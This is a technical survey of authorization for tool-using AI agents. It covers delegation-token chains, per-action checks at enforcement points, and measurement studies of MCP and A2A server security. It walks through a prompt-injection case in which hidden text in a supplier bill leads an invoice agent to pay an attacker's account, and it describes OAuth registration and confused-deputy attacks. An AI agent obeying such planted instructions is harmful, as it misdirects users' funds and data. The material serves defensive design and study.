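The other reply is that the chain is meant to limit the damage when an agent goes wrong, not to judge intentions. Here it reduces the largest possible payment from €5,000 to €1,250 and the possible payees from three to one. That is a good defense of attenuation, provided that someone chooses the limits well. The chain can carry a precise limit through any number of agents, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be. *CAPMAS* (2026), which uses macaroons for agents, calls it inherently intractable to derive perfectly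 minimal permissions from arbitrary requests in ordinary language, and instead retrieves suitable restrictions from a prepared set.

### Size, privacy, withdrawal and adoption

A longer chain makes the request larger. An AIP token with five delegations takes less than 2.5 kilobytes, but a single token in Niyikiza's format typically takes 1 to 4 kilobytes. The three tokens in the example could exceed the 4 to 8 kilobytes that many web servers accept in their headers. Niyikiza recommends sending the chain in the body of the request instead. Liu and colleagues suggest that the token refer to policies and evidence stored elsewhere, but then the receiver has to look them up and can no longer check everything offline.

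The chain can also reveal business information. Suppose an outside vendor runs the currency agent. The agent has to pass on all three tokens, and the vendor can read the other suppliers' names and the €5,000 limit in them because they are signed but not encrypted. Under Prasad and colleagues' method, the authorization server can disclose the full list of agents, part of it or only the current one. Disclosing less protects the other agents' names, but a receiver can't base a decision on agents it can't see. The method also wouldn't hide the supplier list in Niyikiza's chain, because the payments server has to compare each token's limits with those before it.

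Withdrawing a grant partway along the chain is harder still. Suppose the company discovers at 09:06 that an intruder controls the invoice agent. With ordinary token exchange, revoking the invoice agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the currency agent's, because Jones treats the exchange as a one-time event. An offline chain, like any JWT that the payments server checks by itself, also keeps working after the company withdraws the grant.

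Niyikiza accepts this in exchange for offline checking and relies on short lifetimes. Here the currency agent's token would expire four minutes later, but the intruder could use the invoice agent's token to derive new ones until 09:30. AIP also relies mainly on short lifetimes. *AgentCap* (2026) checks for revocation at every hop, and a July 2026 IETF draft describes revocation that cascades through the chain in real time. Both need up-to-date information about which grants are still valid, so the payments server could no longer check the chain entirely by itself.

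The last difficulty is getting everyone to use the same format. Each agent in a narrowing chain must be able to derive tokens, and the payments server must understand every restriction in them. Niyikiza requires the server to refuse a call if it doesn't recognize a restriction, because ignoring the restriction would give the agent more authority than the issuer intended. *InterSAGE* (2026) criticizes AIP for requiring a Datalog engine at the verifier and proposes simpler set comparisons. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token, even with OAuth's existing `act` field.

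Some of these proposals may merge. *Agent Delegation Chain*, an IETF draft from September 2026, reuses OAuth's token formats and is meant to converge with Niyikiza's draft and one other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that the general idea of preserving and narrowing the chain comes from a few early sources and isn't yet a consensus.

A company doesn't have to wait for them to agree if all three agents use its own login service. The service can issue a narrower token at each exchange and record the actors, which gives most of the benefit without a new format. Offline chains are more useful when the agents belong to different companies, but then the currency agent's vendor also has to adopt the format.

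## The view that each action needs its own authorization

A narrowing chain, like the other credentials described so far, has its limits set before the agents start work. At 09:00 the login service sets what the invoice agent may do at 09:40, and by then the agent may have read a dozen bills written by people outside the company. Supporters of per-action authorization instead want each action checked when the agent requests it.

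The principle that a system should check every access, not only the first, is much older than AI agents. Security engineers call it complete mediation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* builds its whole analysis around the tool call, because identity, intent, permission and policy all have to be considered together at that point.

### Fixed permissions and changing trust

*SoK*, a survey of agent security research by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), calls the problem a trust-authorization mismatch. An agent's permissions stay the same while it works, but how far anyone should trust it depends on what it has just read. In its example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarize meeting notes or to collect password reset links, depending on what the messages say.

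The invoice agent is in the same position once it has read the bill with the hidden instruction, even though its program and token haven't changed. An attacker usually has to find a bug to take over an ordinary program, but may need only one sentence in a document to take over an agent.

Shi and colleagues divide each step of an agent's work into belief (what the agent takes to be true), intention (what it plans to do) and permission (what the system lets it do). Most of the defenses they surveyed deal with belief or intention, for example by filtering incoming text or detecting unusual tool calls. Shi and colleagues want the system to decide permission again for each action, based on the agent's current beliefs and intentions.

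### The Safety Margin Ratio

Their proposed test is the Safety Margin Ratio (SMR), borrowed from the safety factors that engineers use for bridges and machines. It divides the trust that the system currently has in the agent by the risk of the action:

```
SMR = T(B, I) / R(P)

T(B, I) = T_B × T_I
T_B     ≈ t_prov × t_conf × t_cons
T_I     ≈ t_tool × t_return
R(P)    = max(r_conf, r_rev, r_scope)
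```

`T(B, I)` is the trust capacity, the product of trust in the agent's beliefs (`T_B`) and in its intention (`T_I`). `R(P)` is the risk of the permission it needs. The parts are as follows:

| Symbol | What it measures | Example of a low value |
|---|---|---|
| `t_prov` | Reliability of the information's source | Text from an unknown website |
| `t_conf` | The model's certainty about its own output | The model is guessing |
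| `t_cons` | Agreement between repeated attempts at the same question | The answers contradict each other |
| `t_tool` | Trustworthiness of the tool | An unverified plugin |
| `t_return` | Safety of what the tool is likely to send back | Free text written by outsiders |
| `r_conf` | Sensitivity of the data | Public information |
| `r_rev` | Difficulty of undoing the action | Reading a file |
| `r_scope` | How much else the action could affect | One user's session |

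The system compares the ratio with two thresholds. At or above `θ_high`, the agent may act without asking. Between `θ_low` and `θ_high`, the system asks the user. Below `θ_low`, it refuses. Because the system multiplies the trust scores, one very low score brings the whole ratio down.

Here is the ratio for three requests by the invoice agent, with illustrative scores and thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5:

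| | Read a bill | Pay €1,200 to the account in the supplier records | Pay €1,200 to the account in the hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `t_prov × t_conf × t_cons` | 1.0 × 0.95 × 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.95 × 1.0 | 0.1 × 0.95 × 1.0 |
| `t_tool × t_return` | 1.0 × 0.5 | 1.0 × 1.0 | 1.0 × 1.0 |
| `T(B, I)` | 0.475 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| `R(P)` | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SMR | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

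The ratio puts the three requests in a sensible order, but the genuine payment scores low enough to be refused. Trust can't exceed 1, so an action with a risk of 1.0 can't score above 1.0, and even a perfectly trusted agent could at best get a request for approval. The result depends heavily on numbers that somebody has to choose. If the company rated the risk of a €1,200 payment at 0.5 instead, the genuine payment would score 1.9 and go through, and the fraudulent one would score 0.19.

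The ratings in the last two columns also cover only the source of the account number. Shi and colleagues define `T_B` over everything in the agent's context, which includes an outsider's bill whenever the agent pays one. If that bill lowered `t_prov` to 0.1 for the whole context, the genuine payment would score as badly as the fraudulent one. To tell the two payments apart, the system has to track where each argument came from.

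Shi and colleagues work through a similar attack, in which an advertisement on a web page contains hidden instructions for an agent to transfer money. They give the transfer a risk of 1.0 and calculate a ratio of 0.027, against a threshold of 1.5 that the transfer could never have reached. The system then asks the user to confirm, although their own rule is to refuse when the ratio is that low. They describe the framework as a way to organize existing work rather than a rigid guide for future research, and the formula seems best used the same way.

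### What Rice's theorem implies

Shi and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue mathematically that permissions fixed in advance must fail. The theorem concerns what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have a given behavioral property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Their proof for agents goes like this:

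1. Suppose a perfect checker could tell, for any agent, whether it will ever break its permissions.
2. Take any program and any input. Build an agent that simulates the program on this input and deletes the system's files only if the program eventually stops.
3. The checker's verdict on this agent would reveal whether the program stops.
4. No algorithm can determine that for every program and input (this is the halting problem), so the perfect checker can't exist.

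The proof rules out perfect prediction about every possible agent, but the payments server only has to check one request at a time. Each request contains an amount and a payee, so the server can easily check whether a payment of 12,000 exceeds a limit of 5,000.

A server can keep an agent within its refund limit by adding up the refunds and refusing any that would exceed the limit. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) lists "This agent stays within its refund limit" among the properties that Rice's theorem makes undecidable. This is true of predicting whether an arbitrary program will stay within the limit, which the server doesn't need to do.

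Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a check before each tool call can enforce. Roughly, a rule is enforceable if every violation happens at a definite step that the check can recognize before it takes effect. The check can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by using a counter. It can't enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't take back a payment when the confirmation fails to arrive. It can enforce a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, but it needs a fallible judge to determine whether a text contains personal data.

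Code interpreters make the problem even harder. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) show that a list of approved tools stops helping once it includes an interpreter, because the agent can pass a forbidden program to the interpreter as data. Limits on time and memory make the agent's safety decidable, but Franco and Gershenson prove that deciding it remains intractable in general.

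Suppose the invoice agent can also run Python scripts. Nobody can predict what every script will do, but if a script can move money only by calling the payments server, the server can still check that call. The server can't check a transfer that the script makes another way, such as with a bank password it finds in a file.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) tested how often the difficulty arises in 2.2 million randomly generated programs. About 1.6% of those that the study could classify were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. But every checker that did not simulate a program for its full time budget failed on a program written to defeat it. Prompt injection is also the work of an adversary, so the result for random programs is only mildly reassuring.

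Shi and colleagues extend their argument to systems that examine the context before each step. A harmless command that lists files may prepare for one that deletes them, so they say such a system would have to simulate everything the agent might do next. If so, their own ratio would have the same problem, because they also apply it to one action at a time. But the system can allow the listing and refuse the deletion when the agent requests it.

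So the theorem gives a company good reason to doubt that any review of an agent can guarantee its future behavior, but it doesn't show that limits fixed in advance are useless. The €1,250 ceiling in the currency agent's token was fixed before the payment, and the payments server can enforce it exactly. The server has a hard time checking whether Maria wants a particular payment for a more ordinary reason: it has no precise definition of what she wants and often lacks the information.

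### Eight requirements for an untrusted model

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) make a more practical case in *Delegation Without Trust*. Their standard is that "security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security." They assume that an attacker controls everything the language model outputs and ask whether the agent can still be kept within the authority it received.

They consider four attacks:

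- Hidden text leads an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose.
- An attacker steals a token and uses it elsewhere.
- Hidden text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its task needs.

From these they derive eight requirements. The last column shows their rating of MCP's July 2026 authorization rules:

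| | Requirement | In the payments example | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Traceable delegation | Each agent's authority leads back to Maria's grant | Partial |
| R2 | Narrowing | An agent can pass on only what it has, or less | No |
| R3 | Sender-constrained credentials | A stolen token is useless without the key | Partial |
| R4 | Short lifetimes | The token expires soon after the task | Yes |
| R5 | Key rotation | The system replaces the agent's keys automatically | Partial |
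| R6 | Revocation | A withdrawn grant soon stops working everywhere | Partial |
| R7 | Tamper-evident audit | The log connects each payment to its delegation chain | No |
| R8 | Enforcement outside the model | Ordinary code decides whether to pay | Partial |

Dantuluri and Sundi also examined the default settings of three software frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and rated all three as meeting none of the requirements. They ran a real LangGraph workflow with a script in place of the model, and the calls outside the agent's task went through. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the MCP specification.

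None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks, so the finding is a milder criticism than it may sound. The ratings for MCP are also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Dantuluri and Sundi rate it as lacking R5 and R6 and partly meeting R7. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product of the kind they recommend.

They consider R8 the central requirement because the others depend on it. If the model decides whether a payment is allowed, an attacker who controls the model also controls that decision. A narrow or short-lived token helps only if another component enforces its limits. This argument seems sound and doesn't require an estimate of how often injections succeed.

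But R8 covers only where the decision happens, not what it takes into account. Suppose a system meets all eight requirements and Maria's grant says `payments:create` with no list of payees. Ordinary code would check the request, find it within the grant and pay the account named in the hidden text. Most of the other requirements belong to views already described: R3 to R6 largely match what Kasselman and colleagues call for, and R1 and R2 match the delegation-chain view. Per-action authorization has to give the code in R8 a better test than whether the request falls within the grant.

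### How a per-action check works

The check runs at an enforcement point, which is ordinary code that every tool call must pass through before it takes effect. An instruction in the prompt not to pay strangers doesn't count, because the model can ignore it. Designs differ, but they mostly combine the same steps:

1. The agent's program sends a call, and the enforcement point holds it.
2. The enforcement point checks the token, and the delegation chain if there is one.
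3. It applies fixed rules to the tool and its arguments, such as a limit of €5,000.
4. It looks up where the important arguments came from.
5. It compares the call with the user's request and with what the agent has already done.
6. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.
7. It records the decision and updates any running totals.

For the fourth step, *AgentCap* has the policy's author mark some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction and certain fields the application controls. Free text the agent retrieves is untrusted. The system records which values each source supplied and rejects a protected argument supported only by untrusted text.

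The fifth step is needed because permitted actions can cause harm in combination. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document and then sends a message outside the company. *TraceGrant* (2026) ties each action to an unfinished part of the task, evidence for its arguments and a remaining budget. In such a system, the invoice agent could not pay the same bill twice, because the first payment would use up the permission.

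Some of this requires judgment about language. *ActGov* (2026) uses an isolated model for that, but only to label features of the call, such as the source of an argument. Fixed rules then determine whether the call is allowed. A wrong label can still produce a wrong decision, but a hidden instruction can't simply make the model approve the payment.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly allows a risk score to determine whether a permitted action needs extra approval, but not to override a fixed prohibition. The approval request should show the operation, its arguments and the sources that influenced it, and let the user edit or narrow the action. Requests should be rare, because people who see too many start approving them without reading.

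### The planted invoice

Suppose the invoice agent has read bill 118, whose hidden text gives a new account number. The enforcement point would have a record like this:

```
{
  "token":     { "sub": "maria", "client_id": "invoice-agent",
                 "scope": "payments:create" },
  "tool":      "create_payment",
  "arguments": { "amount": "1200.00 EUR", "payee": "NEW-ACCOUNT" },
  "sources":   { "amount": "bill 118", "payee": "bill 118" },
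  "request":   "pay the bills that came in this week",
  "history":   [ "read bill 118" ]
}
```

The token is valid, the amount is below €5,000, and paying a bill fits Maria's request. But the account number appears only in the bill, so the enforcement point refuses the payment or sends it to Maria for approval. The approval request could now include a warning that the account differs from the one in the supplier records, which is much more useful than showing her the number and hoping she notices that it is wrong.

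A list of approved suppliers would have stopped this payment too. Tracking the source helps when no such list exists or when Maria wants to pay someone new. The enforcement point can accept a plumber's account number if she types it into her instruction, and reject the same number if it appears only in a bill.

| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €1,200 to the supplier's recorded account | Allow | Within the limit, account from company records |
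| €1,200 to the account in the hidden text | Refuse or ask | The account appears only in the bill |
| €12,000 to the account in the hidden text | Refuse | Over the limit |
| €1,900 to the supplier's recorded account, for a delivery that cost €1,200 | Allow | Nothing reveals that the amount is wrong |

The last row shows a gap. The amount of a bill nearly always comes from the bill itself, so the company can't require a trusted source for it without refusing most genuine payments. It could compare the bill with a purchase order, if there is one. The enforcement point would also hold up a payment after a supplier had changed banks, and someone would have to call the supplier to confirm the change.

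### Who writes the policy

Someone has to decide which arguments need a trusted source, which sources count as trusted, and when to ask. A company might manage this for payments, but an agent with a hundred tools would need many rules.

In *ToolFence* (2026), a language model writes the rules for each task. It receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an instruction hidden in a bill can't influence it. The rules set which tools the agent may call, how often, and where each sensitive argument must come from.

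This saves much of the work of writing rules, but the model still has to use some judgment. Maria's request doesn't name a payee, so the model has to choose where to get the account number. The attack fails if it uses the supplier records, but if it uses the bill, which is a natural reading of "pay the bills", the rule will allow a payment to the attacker's account. The company would therefore do better to write the rules for payments itself and let the model write those for less dangerous tools.

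### What the payments server can see

The payments server doesn't normally receive Maria's request or the bill, so it can't carry out the fourth and fifth steps properly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes this as a trade-off. An enforcement point close to the model has more information about the task than one at the service, but it is easier to bypass.

The usual answer is to check each action in more than one place. A check beside the invoice agent can compare the payment with Maria's request and trace the account number. The payments server then applies its own limits. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity company Gluu, argued at a 2026 conference that every service needs its own policy engine. With only a single gateway in front of them, the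 services would have to trust any traffic that had passed it.

The first check could also send the server its findings, such as "account not in supplier records". The server then has to trust whoever runs that check. This is reasonable for the company's own invoice agent, but less so for Books Agent, where the vendor would be vouching for its own product.

### Measuring trust

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the `T` in the Safety Margin Ratio. Shi and colleagues cite benchmarks for some of its parts, but they acknowledge that the field still needs ways to measure a model's certainty that attackers can't manipulate. A model that has accepted the hidden instruction may be entirely confident about the new account number.

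An agent's record cannot simply replace authorization for each action. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out that good past results show competence, not resistance to injection. The evidence for giving a session more authority, such as test results and error rates, also often comes from that same session.

Supporters of per-action authorization can answer by giving up the score. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) instead proposes a few fixed states: normal, restricted, quarantined and reviewed. Definite events, such as repeated refusals or a failed integrity check, move an agent between states, so an operator can see why its state changed. The enforcement point in the invoice example didn't need a score either, only the source of the account number. Without the score, supporters can defend their view more easily, but they can no longer promise to measure how trustworthy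 the agent is at each moment.

### Where this view parts from the IETF draft

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues also lets an agent's behavior affect its access, through security signals that services send each other. For instance, a service that receives a signal that an agent's risk level has risen should reduce the agent's access or re-evaluate its policy before allowing more.

A per-action check has a chance to stop the first fraudulent payment, while a signal can stop only those requested after someone or some system notices a problem. The invoice agent reads the hidden text at 09:20 and requests the payment at 09:21. No system has noticed anything wrong by then, so there is no signal, and the payment goes through unless the payments server's own policy prevents it. If someone detects the fraud at 09:30, a signal can stop the next payment.

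The draft does not forbid such a check. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which proposes its own check before each action, also calls its method complementary to OAuth and workload identity. The disagreement is mostly about what remains unsolved. Supporters of per-action authorization think it is largely the policy that the draft leaves out.

They may also differ over what happens when the check prompts Maria, since the draft doesn't accept a click in the agent's own window as authorization. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) quotes the same rule from the working-group version. It requires a grant from the authorization server as proof that a person approved an action. The grant must cover the action and its arguments and must have been valid when the action ran.

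## Do the failures come from deployment or from design?

Researchers can test Lombardo's claim that the industry has an assembly gap and not a standards gap by looking at which servers fail. If he is right, most of them should be servers whose developers skipped something already in the standards. If servers that follow every rule fail too, the standards need additions, such as a record of delegation or a check on each action.

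For this purpose, it helps to sort failures into three groups:

- A **plain bug** is a coding error that its developer would recognize as one, whatever the specification said.
- A **departure** is a missing check that MCP or OAuth calls for, often one that nobody misses because the login works without it.
- An **allowed choice** is something risky that the specification permits.

Bugs and departures from the identity standards are failures of deployment, but only the departures would disappear if everyone applied the standards in full. Failures caused by choices the standards allow are failures of design.

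### How many servers ask for a token

The largest measurement comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, published in May. They queried FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for traces of MCP and got 28,715 candidate addresses. They then sent each one an MCP handshake request, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. (Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't really an MCP server.)

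| What the server asks for | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| An OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at a random selection of the servers that require no authentication. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, which someone had put online although it was meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses.

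The 40.55% of servers that require no authorization are hard to attribute to either deployment or design. MCP makes authorization optional, so a server that requires none can be fully compliant, and for a public weather service that is the right choice. The customer database is different because its owner never meant to leave it open. The 29% with static keys fit Lombardo's account better. Lombardo's draft describes such keys as an antipattern, so by its standard about 70% of these servers, counting both groups, have not started to deploy acceptable authorization.

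### The 119 servers tested in depth

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well the OAuth servers had built their logins. They limited the test to servers that advertised Dynamic Client Registration, where any program can register itself, because the others would have needed a manual sign-up each time. That left 1,118 servers, and most of those dropped out as well:

| Reason for exclusion | Removed | Left |
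|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of a server already on the list | 387 | 731 |
| No authentication in practice | 32 | 699 |
| Registration didn't exist after all | 50 | 649 |
| Connection or execution failed | 207 | 442 |
| Strict enterprise access controls | 316 | 126 |
| Login finished without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

The 316 servers behind enterprise controls outnumber the tested servers by more than two to one, and they are probably better protected, since their access controls kept the researchers out.

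For the remaining 119, the researchers connected with an ordinary MCP client, recorded the traffic and reconstructed each login from the first request to the token. Their software looked for missing or weak parameters and sent altered requests to see whether the server would accept them. It raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 of them by hand. They did not take over anyone's account.

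All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more of the study's four categories. The researchers obtained nine CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). The table below lists the nine types of flaw. Its last column is an interpretation, because Zhou and colleagues group the flaws by the MCP feature that causes them.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers | Kind |
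|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious registration | A stranger can register a client and have its authorization codes sent to any address | 114 | Allowed choice |
| Blind client trust | The server accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 | Plain bug |
| Layer inconsistency | The server uses PKCE with the agent but not in its own login at another service | 12 | Allowed choice |
| Nested context pollution | The server keeps the return address in a value that passes through the browser, and doesn't notice if someone changes it | 7 | Plain bug |
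| PKCE downgrade | The server accepts a login without PKCE, or with a version that doesn't hash the secret | 81 | Departure |
| Consent page bypass | The approval page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 | Departure |
| Open redirect | The server sends the code to an address the client didn't register | 28 | Departure |
| Weak state | The random value that protects a login against forged requests is missing or predictable | 3 | Departure |
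| Code replay | An authorization code works more than once | 6 | Departure |

The first two rows of the table list the registration flaws, which affected 115 servers, or 96.6%. The counts add up to 335, slightly more than the total of 325 that Zhou and colleagues give.

### Which of these flaws the specification allowed

Suppose an attacker registers a program as "Invoice Agent" at a server Maria uses and lists the attacker's own web address as the place to send codes. The attacker then sends Maria a login link. She sees a genuine login page and approves. The server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. Seven of the nine CVEs were for this flaw.

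The server in this example accepted an unknown program and whatever address the program supplied. This is how open registration works, and MCP's March 2025 revision recommended that servers support it. Zhou and colleagues want servers to keep a list of permitted addresses and want MCP to require such restrictions. But a server can't easily list the addresses of agents that don't exist yet, and open registration was meant to accept unknown agents, so this flaw belongs with the allowed choices.

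It also makes the 96.6% much less surprising, because Zhou and colleagues picked these servers for their open registration and then found that nearly all of them had its main weakness. Their other results are better evidence about deployment. Even if we ignore the registration flaws, 102 of the 119 servers (85.7%) either accepted logins with weak or missing PKCE or hid the return address from the user.

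As sorted in the table, 209 of the 335 flaws are failures of deployment and 126 are choices that the specification allowed. This seems to modestly support Lombardo's view, but the result depends on how one row of 81 flaws is classified. MCP requires agents to use PKCE and authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, so a server that accepts a login without PKCE seems to break the rules. Zhou and colleagues, however, treat enforcement by the server as something MCP only recommended. If they are right, those 81 flaws are also choices that the specification allowed, which raises that total to 207 and leaves 128 failures of deployment.

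The counts also give every flaw equal weight. In one case, a server that edits users' documents accepted both a changed return address and a login without PKCE. Accepting the changed address was the decisive mistake. Zhou and colleagues say the missing PKCE made the stolen code usable, but PKCE doesn't help when the attacker starts the login, as happened here. Of the 28 servers that accepted changed return addresses, 15 accepted an entirely different domain and 13 accepted smaller changes, such as an unusual way of writing an IP address.

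Zhou and colleagues think developers skip these checks because MCP changed so quickly. It went from no authentication rules to a full OAuth framework in about a year, and many developers seem to have built just enough for the login to work. This is a deployment failure, but the people who wrote the specification contributed to it.

### The confused deputy in MCP proxies

Some failures are harder to assign because nobody makes an obvious mistake. Many tool servers are proxies, which connect agents to another company's service, such as an online accounting system. Of the 119 servers, 81 logged in to an outside service in this way. According to the security guidance from Model Context Protocol, a proxy is vulnerable when four things are true:

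- It uses one client identifier at the accounting system for all the agents it serves.
- It lets any agent register itself.
- The accounting system remembers, through a cookie in the user's browser, that the user has approved that identifier.
- The proxy doesn't ask for the user's consent to each agent.

Suppose Tom has connected Books Agent through such a proxy and approved its access to the accounting system. An attacker registers another client with the proxy and gets Tom to open a login link for it. The accounting system recognizes the proxy's identifier and Tom's cookie, so it skips the approval page. The proxy treats this as Tom's consent and sends an authorization code to the attacker's client. The attacker can now use Tom's accounts through the proxy without his approval. The proxy is the confused deputy because it uses the authority Tom gave it for Books Agent on behalf of the attacker's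 client.

The remedy is for the proxy to get Tom's consent itself. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check that list before it sends the user on to the accounting system. Its consent page must name the client, the access it wants and the address that will receive the tokens. If the proxy stores Tom's consent in a cookie, the cookie must specify which client he approved, not just that he "has consented". The proxy may set the cookie that tracks the login only after Tom approves, since otherwise an attacker could build a link that bypasses the consent page.

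Each of the first three conditions is reasonable on its own. The shared identifier may even be unavoidable, because the accounting system may not let agents register individually. The danger comes from the combination, so this looks like a design flaw. However, MCP's guidance now requires consent for each client, so a proxy that still has the flaw is breaking a rule, which makes it a deployment failure. Because a new rule can reclassify a flaw in this way, a count of departures from the rules partly measures how many rules exist. This flaw isn't one of Zhou and colleagues' nine types, so their figures don't show how common it is.

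### Padilla's scans in July

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found an even larger share of servers without OAuth. Padilla collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet scanners, and ran four scans between July 15 and July 24, 2026. The scans confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla tested 414 of them for security flaws, and 380 of those (91.8%) had no OAuth.

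Padilla also reported 68 vulnerabilities, and the published examples are plain bugs. One server inserted the caller's search text directly into a database query. Another would fetch any web address, including an internal one from which cloud servers get their credentials. Requiring a token would have reduced the number of people who could exploit these bugs, but anyone with a valid token still could have.

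Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the results on July 24. Padilla takes this as a sign that people start MCP servers for experiments and previews without any security review. That is plausible, but the scan confirmed a server only if it completed the handshake, so a server would also have disappeared if its owner had started requiring a token for the handshake. Servers with the most severe rating disappeared less often (9 of 41, or 22%), so the dangerous servers were not mainly short-lived.

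Padilla's count of 687 tools that can run shell commands without access controls needs checking before anyone relies on it. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report from the internet-scanning company Censys, had already given the same number in the spring, but as a count of services with system-control functions in a sample of 12,520. Only about 90 of those services had a tool with a name like `run_command`.

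### Why the two studies give different numbers

Padilla's 91.8% includes servers that use static tokens and API keys, which Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% excludes, so the difference between the two doesn't show that things got much worse between May and July. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the samples. MCP requires a protected server to refuse a request that has no token, and Padilla excluded servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error. So the servers that followed this rule most strictly were the least likely to be among the 414. In the July 21 scan only, Padilla also counted servers that allowed tool calls without credentials and found 106 out of 464 (22.8%). That is roughly half of Zhou and colleagues' share, so Padilla's servers look better protected on this measure.

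Zhou and colleagues counted every combination of address and port as a separate server, so a company that runs fifty copies of one server may count fifty times in their percentages. When they later examined 1,118 of these combinations, they found that 387 were redundant.

The results differ again for servers from official listings. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried 179 addresses from two public registries and reached 76 servers. Of these, 63 required authentication and 7 were open.

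| Study | Source of the servers | Servers | Open to anyone | With OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two search engines | 7,973 | 40.55% | 30.45% |
| Padilla, one scan | Eleven sources | 464 | 22.8% | Not given |
| Padilla, audit | Servers that could be tested | 414 | Not given | 8.2% |
| Sohail | Two registries | 76 | 9.2% | Up to 82.9% |

These figures don't establish what share of all MCP servers is open, because none of the samples is a random draw from the more than 21,000 exposed servers Censys had counted by May 6, 2026.

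### Defaults and optional rules

Sohail's data are more useful for comparing the two registries. One of them, Smithery, also hosts the servers it lists and puts an OAuth login in front of them. Of the 56 Smithery servers that Sohail reached, 53 required authentication and none was open. Of the 20 from the other registry, 10 required authentication and 7 were open.

All these developers had the same specification, so it can't explain the difference. Sohail thinks Smithery's default is the likely reason, but cautions that developers who choose the platform may already be more careful. Either way, this supports the view that existing standards work when someone applies them, since the platform's default required no new token format.

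Padilla reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence and calls the lack of authentication structural. MCP was designed for local programs, which the operating system protects, and the quickest way to create a remote server still produces one without a login. Padilla compares this with the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which were also open by default at first and needed a large cleanup. Padilla wants MCP's developer kits to turn OAuth on by default and the specification to require an explicit setting to turn it off.

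On both views, developers will accept whatever the default is. The views differ on who should set it, and a specification that makes authorization optional leaves that decision to each platform.

In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) make a broader case against optional rules. They counted 275 rules in the mid-2025 specification and found that only 59 (21.5%) apply unconditionally. Another 78 are mandatory in certain situations, and 138 are recommendations or options. They argue that attackers can exploit whatever developers leave out. For example, a server should notify the agent when its list of tools changes, but MCP's official Python kit didn't send the notification. A malicious server could therefore add instructions to a tool's description without the agent's program being notified.

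The 21.5% exaggerates the problem somewhat. Yang and colleagues count "servers that use HTTP must implement OAuth" as an optional rule because local servers are exempt, but it is mandatory for remote servers. They also judged 1,265 of the 1,270 missing rules they found across ten official kits to be exploitable, which suggests that their test for exploitability doesn't filter out much. Still, the maintainers acknowledged 20 of the 26 problems they reported, and rated five as high priority. A developer using an official kit could inherit one of these gaps without skipping anything.

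A related weakness is how servers handle permission once they have it. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analyzed 6,137 MCP servers and found that 2,846 of them (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorization. If Maria approves such a server's access to her email, the server may store her approval and apply it to every later caller, including another person's agent. That agent can then reach her email without stealing a token, because the server holds the token and uses it for any caller.

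Huang and colleagues attribute this to each developer writing the authorization logic from scratch and to the protocol having no standard way to identify who is making a tool call. The protocol explanation no longer holds for remote servers that support authorization, since MCP requires a token on every request to them. Reuse by such a server therefore departs from the protocol. The requirement doesn't apply to servers that never adopted authorization, and the 46.4% figure doesn't separate the two groups.

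### A2A agents that follow every rule

The strongest evidence for a design problem comes from A2A. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked what an attacker could do if everyone obeyed the specification, followed all its recommendations and switched on every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards. They used language models to turn the text of A2A 1.0 into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for sequences of permitted steps that violate one of A2A's own security goals. About a quarter of the candidates failed expert review, leaving eleven weaknesses.

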